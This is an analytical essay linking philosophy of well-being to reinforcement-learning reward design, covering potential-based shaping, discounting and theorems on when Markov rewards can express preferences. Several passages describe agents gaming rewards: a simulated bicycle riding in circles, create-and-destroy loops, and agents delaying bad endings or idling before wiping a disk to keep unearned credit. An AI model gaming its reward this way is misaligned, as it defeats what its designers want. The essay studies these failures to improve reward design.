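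This is a good objection when luck determines the ending, but it has less force when people undo their own work. Kauppinen imagines a "Martin Luther Bling", whose life is the same as Martin Luther King's until 1966. He then sells his name to advertisers and opens a segregated theme park, which seriously damages what the civil rights movement has achieved. Bling's last years are somewhat more comfortable than King's, but Kauppinen thinks Bling's life as a whole is worse for him. An additivist could say that the damage is bad for other people and has little to do with how well Bling's own life went. That is harder to believe if he had spent most of his life trying to achieve racial equality.

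### Can revaluing the moments save the sum?

A more ambitious defence of additivism is to accept that connections between events matter and include them in the value of each moment. Dorsey gives the example of the Heisman Trophy, the best-known award in American college football. Winning it would be better for someone who had worked towards it for years than for someone who won it by accident. He thinks later events matter too, so the moment of winning is worth more if it leads to further success than if disgrace follows.

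For example, suppose the troubled years are worth −10 and the happy years 20, and we judge the life with the divorce to be worth 10 and the life with the repaired marriage to be worth 18.

| | Troubled years | Happy years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce and remarriage | −10 | 20 | 10 |
| Repaired marriage, moments valued separately | −10 | 20 | 10 |
| Repaired marriage, troubled years revalued | −2 | 20 | 18 |
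| Repaired marriage, happy years revalued | −10 | 28 | 18 |

Revaluing the troubled years is closer to what Velleman means by redeeming them, but it requires that later events can change the value of earlier moments. In *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, Brown imagines an athlete who becomes conceited after winning a trophy and behaves so badly at an anniversary celebration a year later that he loses all his friends. On this view, he may have been much less well off when he received the trophy than he seemed. Brown finds this implausible because nobody could then know how well off they were until their life was over.

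Hersch and Weltman avoid this problem by letting a moment's value depend on the past and on expectations of the future, but never on what actually happens later. In their example, an actor, Val, wins an Academy Award after years of obscurity. Those years make the win worth more, but their own value doesn't change. This corresponds to the last row of the table.

Brown has another objection, which applies to both kinds of revaluation. Velleman's rising and falling lives are supposed to have equal sums. If those sums already include the value of the connections between events, an additivist must say that the lives are equally good, which contradicts the intuition the example was meant to explain. If the sums leave the connections out, including them gives the rising life a higher total, so the example no longer compares lives with equal sums. Hersch and Weltman accept the second option, saying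 that we can't change the slope of a life while keeping its total the same, because changing the slope changes what comes before and after each moment.

This seems to save additivism only in form, not in substance. If the value of each moment can depend on the others, we can always write the value of a finite trajectory as a sum, just as we can when rewards depend on the full history. The existence of such a sum is therefore no evidence of how the person values the trajectory.

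Additivism is a stronger claim if it requires each part of a life to contribute the same amount whatever else happens. We can test whether the ten troubled years do so by replacing them with ten neutral years worth 0, and supposing that either life would then be worth 20. The troubled years contribute −10 to the life with the divorce, lowering its value from 20 to 10, but only −2 to the life with the repaired marriage, lowering its value from 20 to 18. Revaluing years doesn't change these totals, so it can't remove the difference, and the revalued sums are additive in form only.

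Dorsey comes close to accepting this. He says that his version of additivism would rank lives exactly as Velleman's view does, and that the difference between them matters very little. The choice does matter to someone designing a reward, though it may not to a philosopher. The −2 depends on events that haven't happened when the troubled years end, so nobody could give it as a reward at the time. The 28 depends only on the past, so a designer could give it using a reward that depends on history.

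Hersch and Weltman's view is substantive because it rules out some judgements. Suppose a physicist called Albert dies a year before finishing his life's work, and his student Joan is well placed to complete it. If a freak event then stops her, Hersch and Weltman say that Albert's life was no worse for him, unless the dead can have well-being. But people change their ratings of a life because of what happens after it ends, and on this view most of those changes must be errors.

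### Counting experience as it is lived

Kahneman distinguished *experienced utility*, how good or bad an experience is while it happens, from *remembered utility*, how good or bad it seems afterwards. He argued for judging an episode by adding up its experienced utility over time. By that standard, the longer cold-water trial is worse, and the students who chose to repeat it made a mistake.

This verdict doesn't depend on accepting additivism in general. The milder 30 seconds did nothing to repair or justify the 60 seconds before them, and the extra time didn't help the students achieve any goal. The case is much like Dorsey's pleasure machines, with pain in place of pleasure. Only someone who thinks improvement is valuable in itself has a reason to defend the students' choice, and even they would have to think the improvement was worth another 30 seconds of discomfort.

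The philosopher Roy Perrett has discussed a practical version of the problem, which is whether to prolong someone's pain to give them a better memory of it. An additivist can sometimes say yes, because memories affect later experiences. If a few more minutes of mild pain lower a patient's total by 5 but prevent dread before the next examination that would have lowered it by 8, prolonging the procedure gives a higher sum. If the patient will never think about the procedure again, the extra pain has no later benefit. The better memory doesn't show that the procedure hurt less in either case. Prolonging the pain also raises a question of consent, since a patient who knew about the trade might refuse it.

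Experienced utility is a poor guide to the marriages, though, because the two lives feel equally good from day to day. That makes them equally good lives only if feelings are all that count. Kauppinen argues that people are agents as well as subjects of experience, which is why most of us wouldn't exchange a successful career for a perfect illusion of one. He doesn't extend this to most animals, and sees no reason to think that an unhappy puppyhood followed by a joyous adulthood is better for a dog than the reverse.

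So the cold-water preference is probably a mistake, but the preference for the repaired marriage is probably a value, or at least a preference we have no good reason to dismiss.

### Copying, correcting or asking again

If a preference about endings is a value, a system that learns from people's judgements should copy it. The system has to distinguish a repaired marriage from a replaced one even when the days feel the same in both, which it can't do if its only training data are ratings of separate moments. But copying every such preference would be risky, because a system that learned the cold-water students' choices could get higher scores by adding milder pain to the end of an unpleasant procedure.

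If the preference is a mistake, the designer can correct it by collecting ratings during the experience and adding them up. This would work well for the cold water, but for the marriages it would remove a preference that many people may still hold after careful thought. The designer would then be deciding a disputed question about well-being for everyone else, probably without noticing.

Asking people again under better conditions is usually safer when it is feasible. It helps to give them a full record, make clear that nothing follows the ending, and vary the slope of events separately from the connection between them. One pair of trajectories could have the same ups and downs but differ in whether the later success depended on the earlier effort. Another could contain unconnected events in rising or falling order. If people stop caring about the order of unconnected events once they see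 the full record, that preference is a good candidate for correction. The case for copying a preference is much stronger if they still care whether the effort paid off.

Even careful answers may depend on when we ask. Kauppinen considers an objection from Bradley about Don, who has been married to Betty for twenty years and could leave her for someone else. The years ahead would be slightly better with the new partner, but staying would make his life as a whole better because it would redeem the earlier struggles. If Don cares mainly about his future, he would choose Betty at the start of his life and the new partner twenty years into the marriage, although he has learned nothing new. Bradley thinks this makes no sense, but Kauppinen accepts it on the grounds that what lies in Don's future has changed.

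With an ordinary sum of rewards, the option with the best future also gives Don the best whole life, because the rewards he has already received are the same whichever option he takes. But if an ending can change what the past contributes, one option may have the best future while another gives the best whole life. A person comparing two trajectories from partway through then needs to know whether to judge the whole of each one or only what remains.

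## Can a discounted sum reward a good final state and take back credit for undone work?

Don's best future and his best whole life can differ because how things end changes what his past contributes. An ending can also cancel earlier work without causing this conflict, if the present state shows what the agent has done and undone. For example, if the state shows whether a report is on the disk, a Markov reward can give the agent credit for writing the report and take the credit back if the agent deletes it.

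The method uses a *potential*, a number Φ(s) that says how good each state s is. At every step the agent receives

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

In the disk example, suppose the potential is 0 for an untouched disk with no report, 10 for a disk with a report, and 1 for a wiped disk. With γ = 1, the changes in potential are the rewards that represented the four values earlier: 10 for writing the report, −9 for wiping a disk that holds one, and 1 for wiping an empty disk. After a wipe, there is no need to record whether the disk ever held a report.

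### Only the two ends are left

Write Φ₀ for the potential of the first state, Φ₁ for the next, and so on. Over three steps the discounted return is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀.

Every potential in the middle appears twice, with opposite signs and the same weight, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a *telescoping* sum. For a trajectory of T steps it comes to

γ^T Φ(final) − Φ(first).

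With γ = 1, the return is Φ(final) − Φ(first). Trajectories from the same start have the same Φ(first), so the return ranks them only by their final state.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh identify which preferences have a utility of the form Φ(final) − Φ(first). They add one condition, *path-obliviousness*, to the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Roughly, it requires that a comparison between two lotteries over trajectories depend only on how likely each lottery is to end in each state. If some state can lead to all the others, preferences have a utility of this form exactly when they meet all five conditions. The potential Φ is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

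Path-obliviousness implies that any two routes between the same two states are equally good. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh think this suits chess, tennis and freestyle swimming, where only the result matters, but not gymnastics or diving, where judges score the performance itself. They also prove that it is a stronger condition than additivity. Every path-oblivious preference can be represented as a sum of Markov rewards, but many such sums depend on the route.

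A potential alone therefore can't account for anything that doesn't affect the final state. The short and long cold-water trials both end with a hand out of the water, so a potential that depended only on the hand's position would give them the same value, however much they hurt. A designer can account for such things by adding ordinary rewards. If writing the report uses computing time worth 2, an extra reward of −2 for writing accounts for that time, and wiping the disk doesn't cancel it. The sum can therefore include some rewards that later events cancel and others that they don't.

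The designer must decide which is which, and the state must record whatever the agent can undo. If the state doesn't record a betrayal, no potential can depend on it.

### How discounting weakens an ending

When γ is below 1, the final potential has a weight of γ^T, which shrinks as the trajectory gets longer. With γ = 0.99, an ending worth 1 at step 100 contributes 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 1 ≈ 0.37, while an ending worth 5 at step 300 contributes 0.99³⁰⁰ × 5 ≈ 0.25. The agent should therefore choose the worse ending. The later ending would have to be worth about 7.5 to make up for the 200-step delay.

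By the same arithmetic, an ending worth −10 contributes about −3.7 at step 100 but only −0.5 at step 300. An agent that can't avoid a bad ending therefore gains by delaying it, even if the person who set the task thinks it equally bad whenever it comes.

This difficulty arises only when trajectories can end at different times. If they all have the same length T, the factor γ^T is the same for all of them, so it only changes the unit of the utility, and the discounted return still represents the preference over lotteries.

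Discounting also makes the zero point of the potential matter, which it doesn't in utility theory. Suppose we subtract 6 from every potential in the example above, so that the endings are worth −5 and −1 instead of 1 and 5. The gap between them is still 4, and with γ = 1 the ranking would stay the same. With γ = 0.99, though, the endings contribute about −1.83 and −0.05, so the agent should wait for the later one. A designer therefore can't set a discounted reward by asking people only how much better one ending is than another.

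If a trajectory never ends, its return has no final-state term. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that γ^T Φ(final) goes to zero as T grows, as long as the potentials are bounded. Every endless trajectory from the same start therefore has the same return, −Φ(first).

Setting γ = 1 removes these problems, but it is usually safe only for tasks in which every policy eventually reaches an end, because otherwise undiscounted rewards can add up to infinity. Another option is to multiply the final potential by 1/γ^T, which needs a step counter in the state. The multiplier is already about 20 at step 300, and it keeps growing.

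### Creating and destroying in a loop

Taking credit back matters most when the agent can do the same work again. Suppose an agent can create an object at one step and destroy it at the next, for as long as it likes. A designer who wants the object to exist might pay 1 for creating it and nothing for destroying it. With γ = 0.99, creating it once and stopping is worth 1. Creating and destroying it forever is worth

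1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 50.

A flat penalty of 1 for destroying the object seems to correct this, but it arrives one step after the payment it is meant to cancel and so counts for slightly less. The endless loop is then worth

1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + … = 1/(1 + γ) ≈ 0.50,

which is still better than doing nothing. The surplus is larger when the agent waits. If it creates the object at the first step and destroys it 300 steps later, it keeps 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95 of the credit for something that no longer exists. A bigger fixed penalty can't solve this in general, because a penalty that cancels the payment exactly after one delay is too large for shorter delays and too small for longer ones.

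With a potential of 1 when the object exists and 0 when it doesn't, creating the object gives a reward of 0.99 and destroying it gives −1. If the agent destroys it one step later, discounting reduces the −1 to −0.99, and the two rewards cancel exactly. After 300 steps, discounting reduces the −1 much further, but the total is still zero because the agent also receives 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01 on each step that it keeps the object.

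The charge has an awkward consequence when the task never ends. The table shows the values with γ = 0.99.

| Reward rule | Create once and keep forever | Create and destroy forever | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for creating, 0 for destroying | 1 | 50.25 | 0 |
| +1 for creating, −1 for destroying | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Change in potential, γΦ(next) − Φ(current) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The potential removes the incentive to loop, but it also removes any incentive to create the object. The agent receives 0.99 for creating it, and the penalties for keeping it forever add up to the same amount. The agent keeps the 0.99 only if the task ends while the object exists.

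The flat penalty is more sensible than it first appears. Paying the plain difference Φ(next) − Φ(current) while discounting gives an endless trajectory the return

(1 − γ)(Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + γ²Φ₃ + …) − Φ₀.

The weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the discounted sum is a weighted average of the potentials along the way, minus the initial potential. The loop is worth 0.50 because the object exists about half the time. That value is reasonable for a bridge that people use every day, but it can give credit for useless work on a report that someone needs at the end of the month, because the report may not exist then.

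### The bicycle that rode in circles

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a loop like these in an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a simple version of the problem. A bicycle moves along a line of four positions towards a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and any other move gives −1. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip earns 1. Because there is no discounting, riding back and forth for long enough earns more than reaching the goal. If the designer instead adds the change in a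 potential that rises by 3 with each position, a step forward still gives 2 but a step back gives −4. A round trip then totals −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

Adding extra rewards to guide learning in this way is called *reward shaping*. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced several known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that were not differences in potential. They proved that adding a difference in potential, γΦ(next) − Φ(current), to the reward never changes which policies are best. Apart from rescaling the original reward, any other addition based on transitions can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

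The proof uses the same cancellation. In an endless discounted task, the potentials subtract Φ(first) from every policy's return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Bahrpeyma points out that individual steps around a loop can still have positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its return by going around the loop.

Ng and colleagues wanted a potential that would help an agent learn without changing which policy is best. A designer who wants to express a preference about endings needs the potential to change which policy is best. This difference matters in tasks that end, where the term γ^T Φ(final) remains. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the final potential must be zero, because no later transition will subtract it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*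 (2026), which builds its potentials using a model trained on images and text, keeps the same rule.

In the disk example, this rule would replace every final potential with 0. An agent that had written the report would lose its 10 points on the last step, and all four trajectories would have a return of 0. That is correct if another reward already describes what the person wants, but if the potential is the only description, the return no longer reflects the person's preference.

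Some designers leave the final potential in place even when they only want to speed up learning. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task with a reward only for reaching a goal. If the final potential is zero, all trajectories that miss the goal have the same return, however close the agent came. The paper's method therefore keeps non-zero final potentials to speed up learning, and gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

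### When finishing looks worse than going round

Rewards based on potentials don't create an incentive to loop, but they also don't remove one that the original rewards create. Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks in which the designer cares about the undiscounted total but trains the agent on the discounted return because training is more stable that way.

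In their example, an agent receives a reward of −1 for moving from one state to another. From there it can finish, for another −1, or go back to the first state for a reward of γ. With γ = 0.99, each round trip adds −0.01 to the undiscounted total, so going round forever has a total of minus infinity, while finishing has a total of −2. But the discounted return is −1 for going round forever and −1 − 0.99 = −1.99 for finishing, so maximizing discounted return selects the policy with the worst possible undiscounted total.

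Yin and colleagues conclude that raising γ towards 1 may not help when an environment contains cycles. Their example supports the weaker claim that no single γ below 1 is safe for every environment, because the reward for going back is itself γ, so the environment changes whenever γ does. If we fix that reward at 0.99 and raise γ to 0.999, going round forever is worth about −5.5 and finishing about −2, so the higher γ solves the problem in this environment by making it better for the agent to finish.

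Their other remedy is to change the value of the final state. Setting it to 2/γ, or about 2.02, raises the discounted return of finishing to −0.01, which is better than going round. They also work out when this remedy succeeds in deterministic tasks with the same reward at every step. If that reward is −1 and γ = 0.99, never finishing has a return of −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. An agent should then finish as soon as possible if the final state's value is above −100, and put it off forever if the value is below that.

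Yin and colleagues treat the final value as a setting to tune, which is reasonable when it has no meaning of its own. But if the final value represents how much someone likes an ending, tuning it to prevent stalling also changes the stated preference. Suppose someone values two endings at −150 and −120, and each step gives a reward of −1. An agent that can choose between them should prefer never to finish. Raising both values by 100 makes the agent finish promptly and keeps the gap of 30, but it also makes the agent more willing to accept the worse ending if it comes sooner.

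### Progress at the end and progress on the way

A recent method for training language-model agents lets the designer choose how much undone work should count. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) use an existing language model to estimate how much of a task an agent has completed. For each task, they use the task description and one successful attempt to draw up a scale of milestones from 0 (no progress) to 1 (completion). The model places the agent's current situation on this scale, and that value is the situation's potential. The model receives the history of the interaction as well as the latest observation, so the potential can depend on information that an ordinary state would not include.

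The reward at each step is the task's own reward plus γΦ(next) − Φ(current). Zhao and colleagues add up these rewards with a smaller discount factor, γρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ = 1, the potentials telescope as before, leaving only the current and final ones. If ρ is below 1, the intermediate potentials no longer cancel completely, and the one k steps ahead keeps a weight of γ^k(1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1). If ρ = 0, only the immediate change in potential counts.

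The effect is easiest to see with γ = 1 and three steps. The table leaves out the task's own reward.

| What the agent does | Potentials | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the work early and keeps it | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Completes the work at the last step | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Completes the work early, then undoes it | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

With ρ = 1, the ranking depends only on the final state. With ρ = 0.5, completing the work and then undoing it scores higher than completing it late. Even adding a reward of 1 for success at the last step raises the score for late completion only to 0.5. Zhao and colleagues intend the return to depend on progress along the way, and say that it is no longer the kind of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged.

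They tested the method on simulated household and science tasks, with three language models as agents, and compared it with GRPO, which scores several attempts at the same task against each other using only whether each attempt succeeded. The potentials raised success rates in all six comparisons, by 3 to 8 percentage points and by 5 on average. This is good evidence that judging progress helps, but it doesn't show how much ρ contributed, because the new method also gives each step its own credit, while GRPO gives the whole attempt a single score.

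A lower ρ also makes the return more sensitive to errors by the judge, the model that supplied the potentials. When the potentials telescope fully, an error about an intermediate state cancels out of the return computed from the first step, and only errors about the first and final states remain. With ρ below 1, errors about intermediate states stay in the sum. The judge chose the right milestone 87% of the time on the household tasks and 70% on the science tasks.

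The table gives the return from the first step, but training credits each action with the return from its own step onwards. With ρ = 0.5, the agent that undoes its work therefore gets 0.75 for completing it and −1 for undoing it. This may be a good way to teach the agent which action was the mistake, but it would be a poor way to score the whole trajectory for someone who needed the work at the end, because the agent keeps most of the credit for work it has undone.

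## Can a later event cancel the worth of an earlier one in a sum of rewards?

A Markov reward can take back the credit for a deleted report if the state shows whether the report exists. But suppose the reward depends only on the command the agent is running, so wiping the disk earns the same reward whether or not it holds a report. Could any such rewards reproduce the four values in the disk example? Those values were 10 for writing the report and leaving the disk alone (AX), 1 for writing it and wiping the disk (AY), 0 for idling and leaving the disk alone (BX), and 1 for idling and wiping the disk (BY).

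### A test with four trajectories

Write a and b for the rewards for writing and idling, and x and y for the rewards for leaving the disk alone and wiping it. With a fixed discount factor γ, the returns are

U(AX) = a + γx and U(BX) = b + γx,

U(AY) = a + γy and U(BY) = b + γy.

Subtracting the second return in each line from the first removes the ending, so

U(AX) − U(BX) = a − b = U(AY) − U(BY).

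Writing the report must therefore add the same amount whichever ending follows. In the disk example, it adds 10 if the agent leaves the disk alone and 0 if the agent wipes it, so no choice of rewards and γ works. The same test applies to any two beginnings of equal length that lead to the same state, each followed by either of two endings. Loewenstein and Prelec's dinner experiment was a version of this test, with home and lobster as the two endings.

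The test also works without asking anyone for numbers. Rearranging the equation gives U(AX) + U(BY) = U(AY) + U(BX), so someone whose values are additive must be indifferent between a coin toss that gives AX or BY and one that gives AY or BX. In the disk example, both tosses give an even chance of a written report and an even chance of a wiped disk, but only the first can leave the person with a report. The first toss is worth 5.5 and the second 0.5.

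The two differences in the test are 10 apart and are computed from four values, so any sum of rewards must get at least one of those values wrong by at least 2.5. A sum of rewards can't even rank the trajectories correctly, because ranking AX above AY requires x to be greater than y, while ranking BY above BX requires y to be greater than x.

Abel and colleagues use four trajectories of the same shape to prove that no Markov reward can express certain orderings of trajectories. As in the earlier example with two states and two actions, the good trajectories use each action once, and the bad ones use the same action twice. Whichever action the agent takes first, the other is the better second action, but a Markov reward must rank the two second actions the same way in both cases. Changing γ or where the actions lead doesn't help.

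Bowling and colleagues call this the *entailment* type of counterexample, because rewards that make the two good policies best also make the two bad ones best. A more familiar case is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which. Four policies do this, but if the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward can make all four better than every other policy.

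A computer can check whether a suitable reward exists. The return of a trajectory is a weighted sum of unknown rewards, so each comparison between two trajectories gives a linear inequality. *Linear programming*, a standard method, then either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. Abel and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. In the disk example, no rewards work because x would have to be both greater and less than y.

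They also used a version of this check to estimate how common such failures are. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable Markov reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. This suggests that the problem isn't confined to contrived examples, but it is weak evidence about how often human preferences fail this check, because people don't choose what they want at random.

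### Letting the discount vary

A fixed discount factor may be the wrong thing to insist on. The utilities for the three cliff paths looked reasonable too, and no fixed γ could represent them. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* solves that problem by letting the discount depend on the state and action. From seven axioms it derives the rule

value = reward(s, a) + γ(s, a) × expected value of what follows,

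where γ(s, a) can even exceed 1 on some steps, provided that there is discounting in the long run. The utilities on the cliff fit this rule. The paper also shows that an ordinary reward with a fixed γ can still give the best policy its correct value, although it may misjudge worse policies.

A varying discount can represent some preferences that fail the four-trajectory test. Suppose an agent either cleans a camera lens or leaves it dirty, then photographs either a rare bird or a pigeon. With a clean lens the photographs are worth 10 and 2, and with a dirty one they are worth half as much, 5 and 1. Cleaning the lens adds 5 if the agent photographs the bird but only 1 if it photographs the pigeon, so no sum with a fixed γ can represent these preferences. A sum with a varying discount can, if both beginnings get a reward of 0 and the discount is 1 after cleaning the lens and 0.5 after leaving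 it dirty.

The disk example is harder. If γ_A is the discount after writing and γ_B is the discount after idling, then

U(AX) − U(AY) = γ_A(x − y),

U(BX) − U(BY) = γ_B(x − y).

These differences should be 9 and −1. Since neither discount is negative, the two differences can't have opposite signs. The discounts can make the choice of ending matter more after writing than after idling, but they can't change which ending is better. Beginnings of different lengths don't help either, because they only give the endings different positive weights.

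It matters here that the person sometimes wants the free space. Suppose they never do, and wiping the disk simply wastes time worth 1. The values are then 10 for AX, −1 for AY, 0 for BX and −1 for BY. The wipe still nullifies the writing, but leaving the disk alone is now better whatever came before. A varying discount can represent these four values, with these settings:

| Event | Reward | Discount on what follows |
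|---|---|---|
| Write the report | 10 | 1 |
| Idle | 0 | 1/11 |
| Leave the disk alone | 0 | Not needed |
| Wipe the disk | −11 | Not needed |

Writing and then wiping gives 10 − 11 = −1, and idling and then wiping gives −11/11 = −1, as required. So a sum with a varying discount can sometimes represent a late event that cancels the worth of an earlier one.

It does this by giving less weight to a wipe that follows idling, which works only for these four trajectories. If the agent writes the report, idles for one step and then wipes the disk, the return is 10 + 0 − 11/11 = 9, so the agent keeps most of the reward for a report that no longer exists. The small discount factor applies after idling whether or not there is a report to lose, so an agent trained on these rewards could learn to idle before wiping.

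### The condition that the disk example breaks

The disk preferences meet all four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions because each trajectory has a utility and lotteries are ranked by expected utility. One of these conditions, *independence*, requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, not change which of the two is preferred. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that the four conditions allow any ordering of trajectories, including one in which the better of two endings depends on the agent's earlier route.

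They exclude such orderings with a fifth condition, *memorylessness*. For any beginning, and any two lotteries over what might follow from the state where it ends, the person must rank the lotteries the same way with the beginning attached as without it. The camera example can meet this condition, since the bird is always better than the pigeon. The disk example violates it because leaving the disk alone is better after writing and worse after idling, and the ranking without a beginning can agree with only one of these.

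Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when they have a utility of the form

u(t, then h) = r(t) + m(t) × u(h),

where t is a transition, h is whatever follows it, and the multiplier m(t) is positive. The proof relies on the fact that a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is unique apart from its zero point and unit. Memorylessness says that putting t in front of every continuation leaves their ranking unchanged. The utilities with t in front must therefore be a shifted and rescaled copy of the utilities without it. The shift is the reward r(t), and the rescaling is the multiplier m(t).

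A stronger condition, *additivity*, removes the multiplier. Suppose two lotteries have the same chance of starting with a particular beginning. Additivity requires that replacing this beginning in both lotteries with another that leads to the same state never change which lottery is better. The camera example fails this condition. Suppose the agent takes a photograph if a coin lands heads, and the person gets an unrelated prize if it lands tails. The first offer is a photograph of the bird or a prize worth 0. The second is a photograph of the pigeon or a prize worth 6.

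| | Bird, or a prize worth 0 | Pigeon, or a prize worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean lens | 5 | 4 |
| Dirty lens | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The first offer is better with a clean lens and the second with a dirty one. The dirty lens reduces the gap between the photographs from 8 to 4, which is less than the 6 on the other side of the coin. If preferences satisfy additivity as well as the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, every multiplier can be 1 and the utility is an undiscounted sum. Additivity is stricter than the four-trajectory test, which allows any fixed γ because it compares only beginnings of equal length.

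Bowling and colleagues bring these cases together in a condition called *temporal γ-indifference*, which is easiest to understand when γ is 1. Suppose you have an even chance of a concert or a visit to the dentist, and you must decide in advance which of the two would come after an hour's queue. The condition requires you to be indifferent because you have the same chance of queueing either way, even though the queue might delay something you are looking forward to.

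For other values of γ the odds are uneven. Let A and B now stand for any two lotteries over what might follow t. The person must be indifferent between

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B alone otherwise;
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A alone otherwise.

Setting the expected utilities equal and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

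Putting t in front therefore multiplies the gap between A and B by γ(t). If B is an empty history with a utility of 0, and r(t) is the utility of t on its own, this becomes

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h).

Their *Markov Reward Theorem* shows that preferences have a utility of this form, with every γ(t) between 0 and 1, exactly when they meet this condition and the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Additivity is equivalent to γ(t) = 1 for every t, and memorylessness is equivalent to γ(t) > 0 for every t. Bowling and colleagues state the second equivalence for γ(t) = 0 as well, but their proof assumes a positive value. Strict memorylessness fails at zero because two continuations of different value become equally good when t precedes them.

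The theorem applies to whatever observations the reward depends on, which needn't be the agent's. Bowling and colleagues also consider a designer who observes more than the agent does. If the designer can see whether the disk contains a report, the disk example no longer violates the condition.

### Early events can scale later ones, but not the reverse

Applying the formula to three transitions in a row gives

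u = r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃.

Each reward is multiplied only by the discounts of the transitions before it, so an event can change how much later rewards count, but not how much earlier ones do.

Suppose a friend's kindness is worth 5 and a betrayal is worth −3. The betrayal makes whatever follows count for a fifth as much, and the kindness leaves what follows unchanged. If the betrayal comes first, the total is −3 + 0.2 × 5 = −2, so the kindness adds only 1. If the kindness comes first, the total is 5 − 3 = 2, and the kindness counts for the full 5. These numbers can describe someone who can't enjoy a favour from a person who once betrayed them, but not someone who thinks the betrayal spoiled the earlier kindness.

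If the discount at an early event is zero, nothing after that event counts. For example, an agent might switch a computer to a demonstration mode that saves nothing, so any report it writes afterwards is worthless. A zero discount at the switch gives the report the right value, but it also removes the value of anything useful the agent later does elsewhere, such as answering an email. Bowling and colleagues allow zero discounts partly so that their theorem covers tasks that end, since nothing after the end counts.

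If the agent writes the report first and destroys it later, the designer can only offset the earlier reward by penalizing the destruction. A reward of −10 for wiping the disk cancels a report worth 10. But it takes away 8 too much if the disk held notes worth 2, and 20 too little if it held three reports worth 10 each. The right penalty depends on what the agent is destroying, and the current transition doesn't include that information.

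Neither order allows a full reversal, in which one event turns another from a gain into a loss. If a player joins the opposing team, a supporter of the old team may count the player's later goals as losses. Representing this would require a negative discount, which the theorem excludes and which would turn every later gain into a loss and every later loss into a gain.

This asymmetry lets the agent ignore the sum and positive multiplier fixed by past events when it chooses its next action, because they apply to all the remaining options and don't affect which is best. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that, if every policy has a well-defined value, some best policy depends only on the current state. If a late event could change the value of earlier ones, the agent would need to know what those earlier events were before choosing.

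### Other preferences that depend on the past

The disk example shows one of several kinds of preference that a Markov reward can't represent. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study three broad classes of task and ask whether a Markov reward can rank all policies correctly. They use this demanding standard because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also needs to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

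Their first class is tasks with several objectives, each with its own reward. They prove that a single Markov reward can represent the combined objective only if that objective amounts to a weighted sum of the separate ones. This excludes judging a policy by its worst score, which produces something close to the disk example. Suppose one objective gives 10 for writing the report and the other gives 10 for leaving the disk alone. The lower score is 10 for AX and 0 for the other three trajectories, so writing the report adds 10 if the disk is left alone and nothing otherwise. The result also excludes pursuing one objective only until it reaches a threshold and then turning to another.

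A dislike of risk creates a similar dependence. Many people would take a certain 5 over a coin toss between 11 and 0, although the toss has an expected value of 5.5. Economists usually model this by giving each further unit less value than the one before, for example by taking the square root of the total. An early gain of 4 then adds 2 if nothing follows. If a gain of 5 follows, the early gain adds only √9 − √5 ≈ 0.76, so the later gain reduces the worth of the earlier one but doesn't cancel it.

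Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards can't represent this when γ is at least 0.5, which covers nearly all practical uses. If two Markov rewards put all trajectories in the same order, their returns can differ only in zero point and unit, so one can't be the square root of the other. This result covers every sequence of states and actions, including those the environment makes impossible. The restriction can disappear in a tree-shaped environment, where only one route leads to each state. The final state then determines the whole history, and the designer can assign any reward there. Skalse and Abate consider this impractical because the designer would need to know the environment in detail.

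The third class, *modal* tasks, concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. One example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. A designer who knows the environment can work out which states allow this and write an ordinary reward, but no single reward works in every environment unless the instruction makes no real difference. Abel and colleagues found a related problem, where a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

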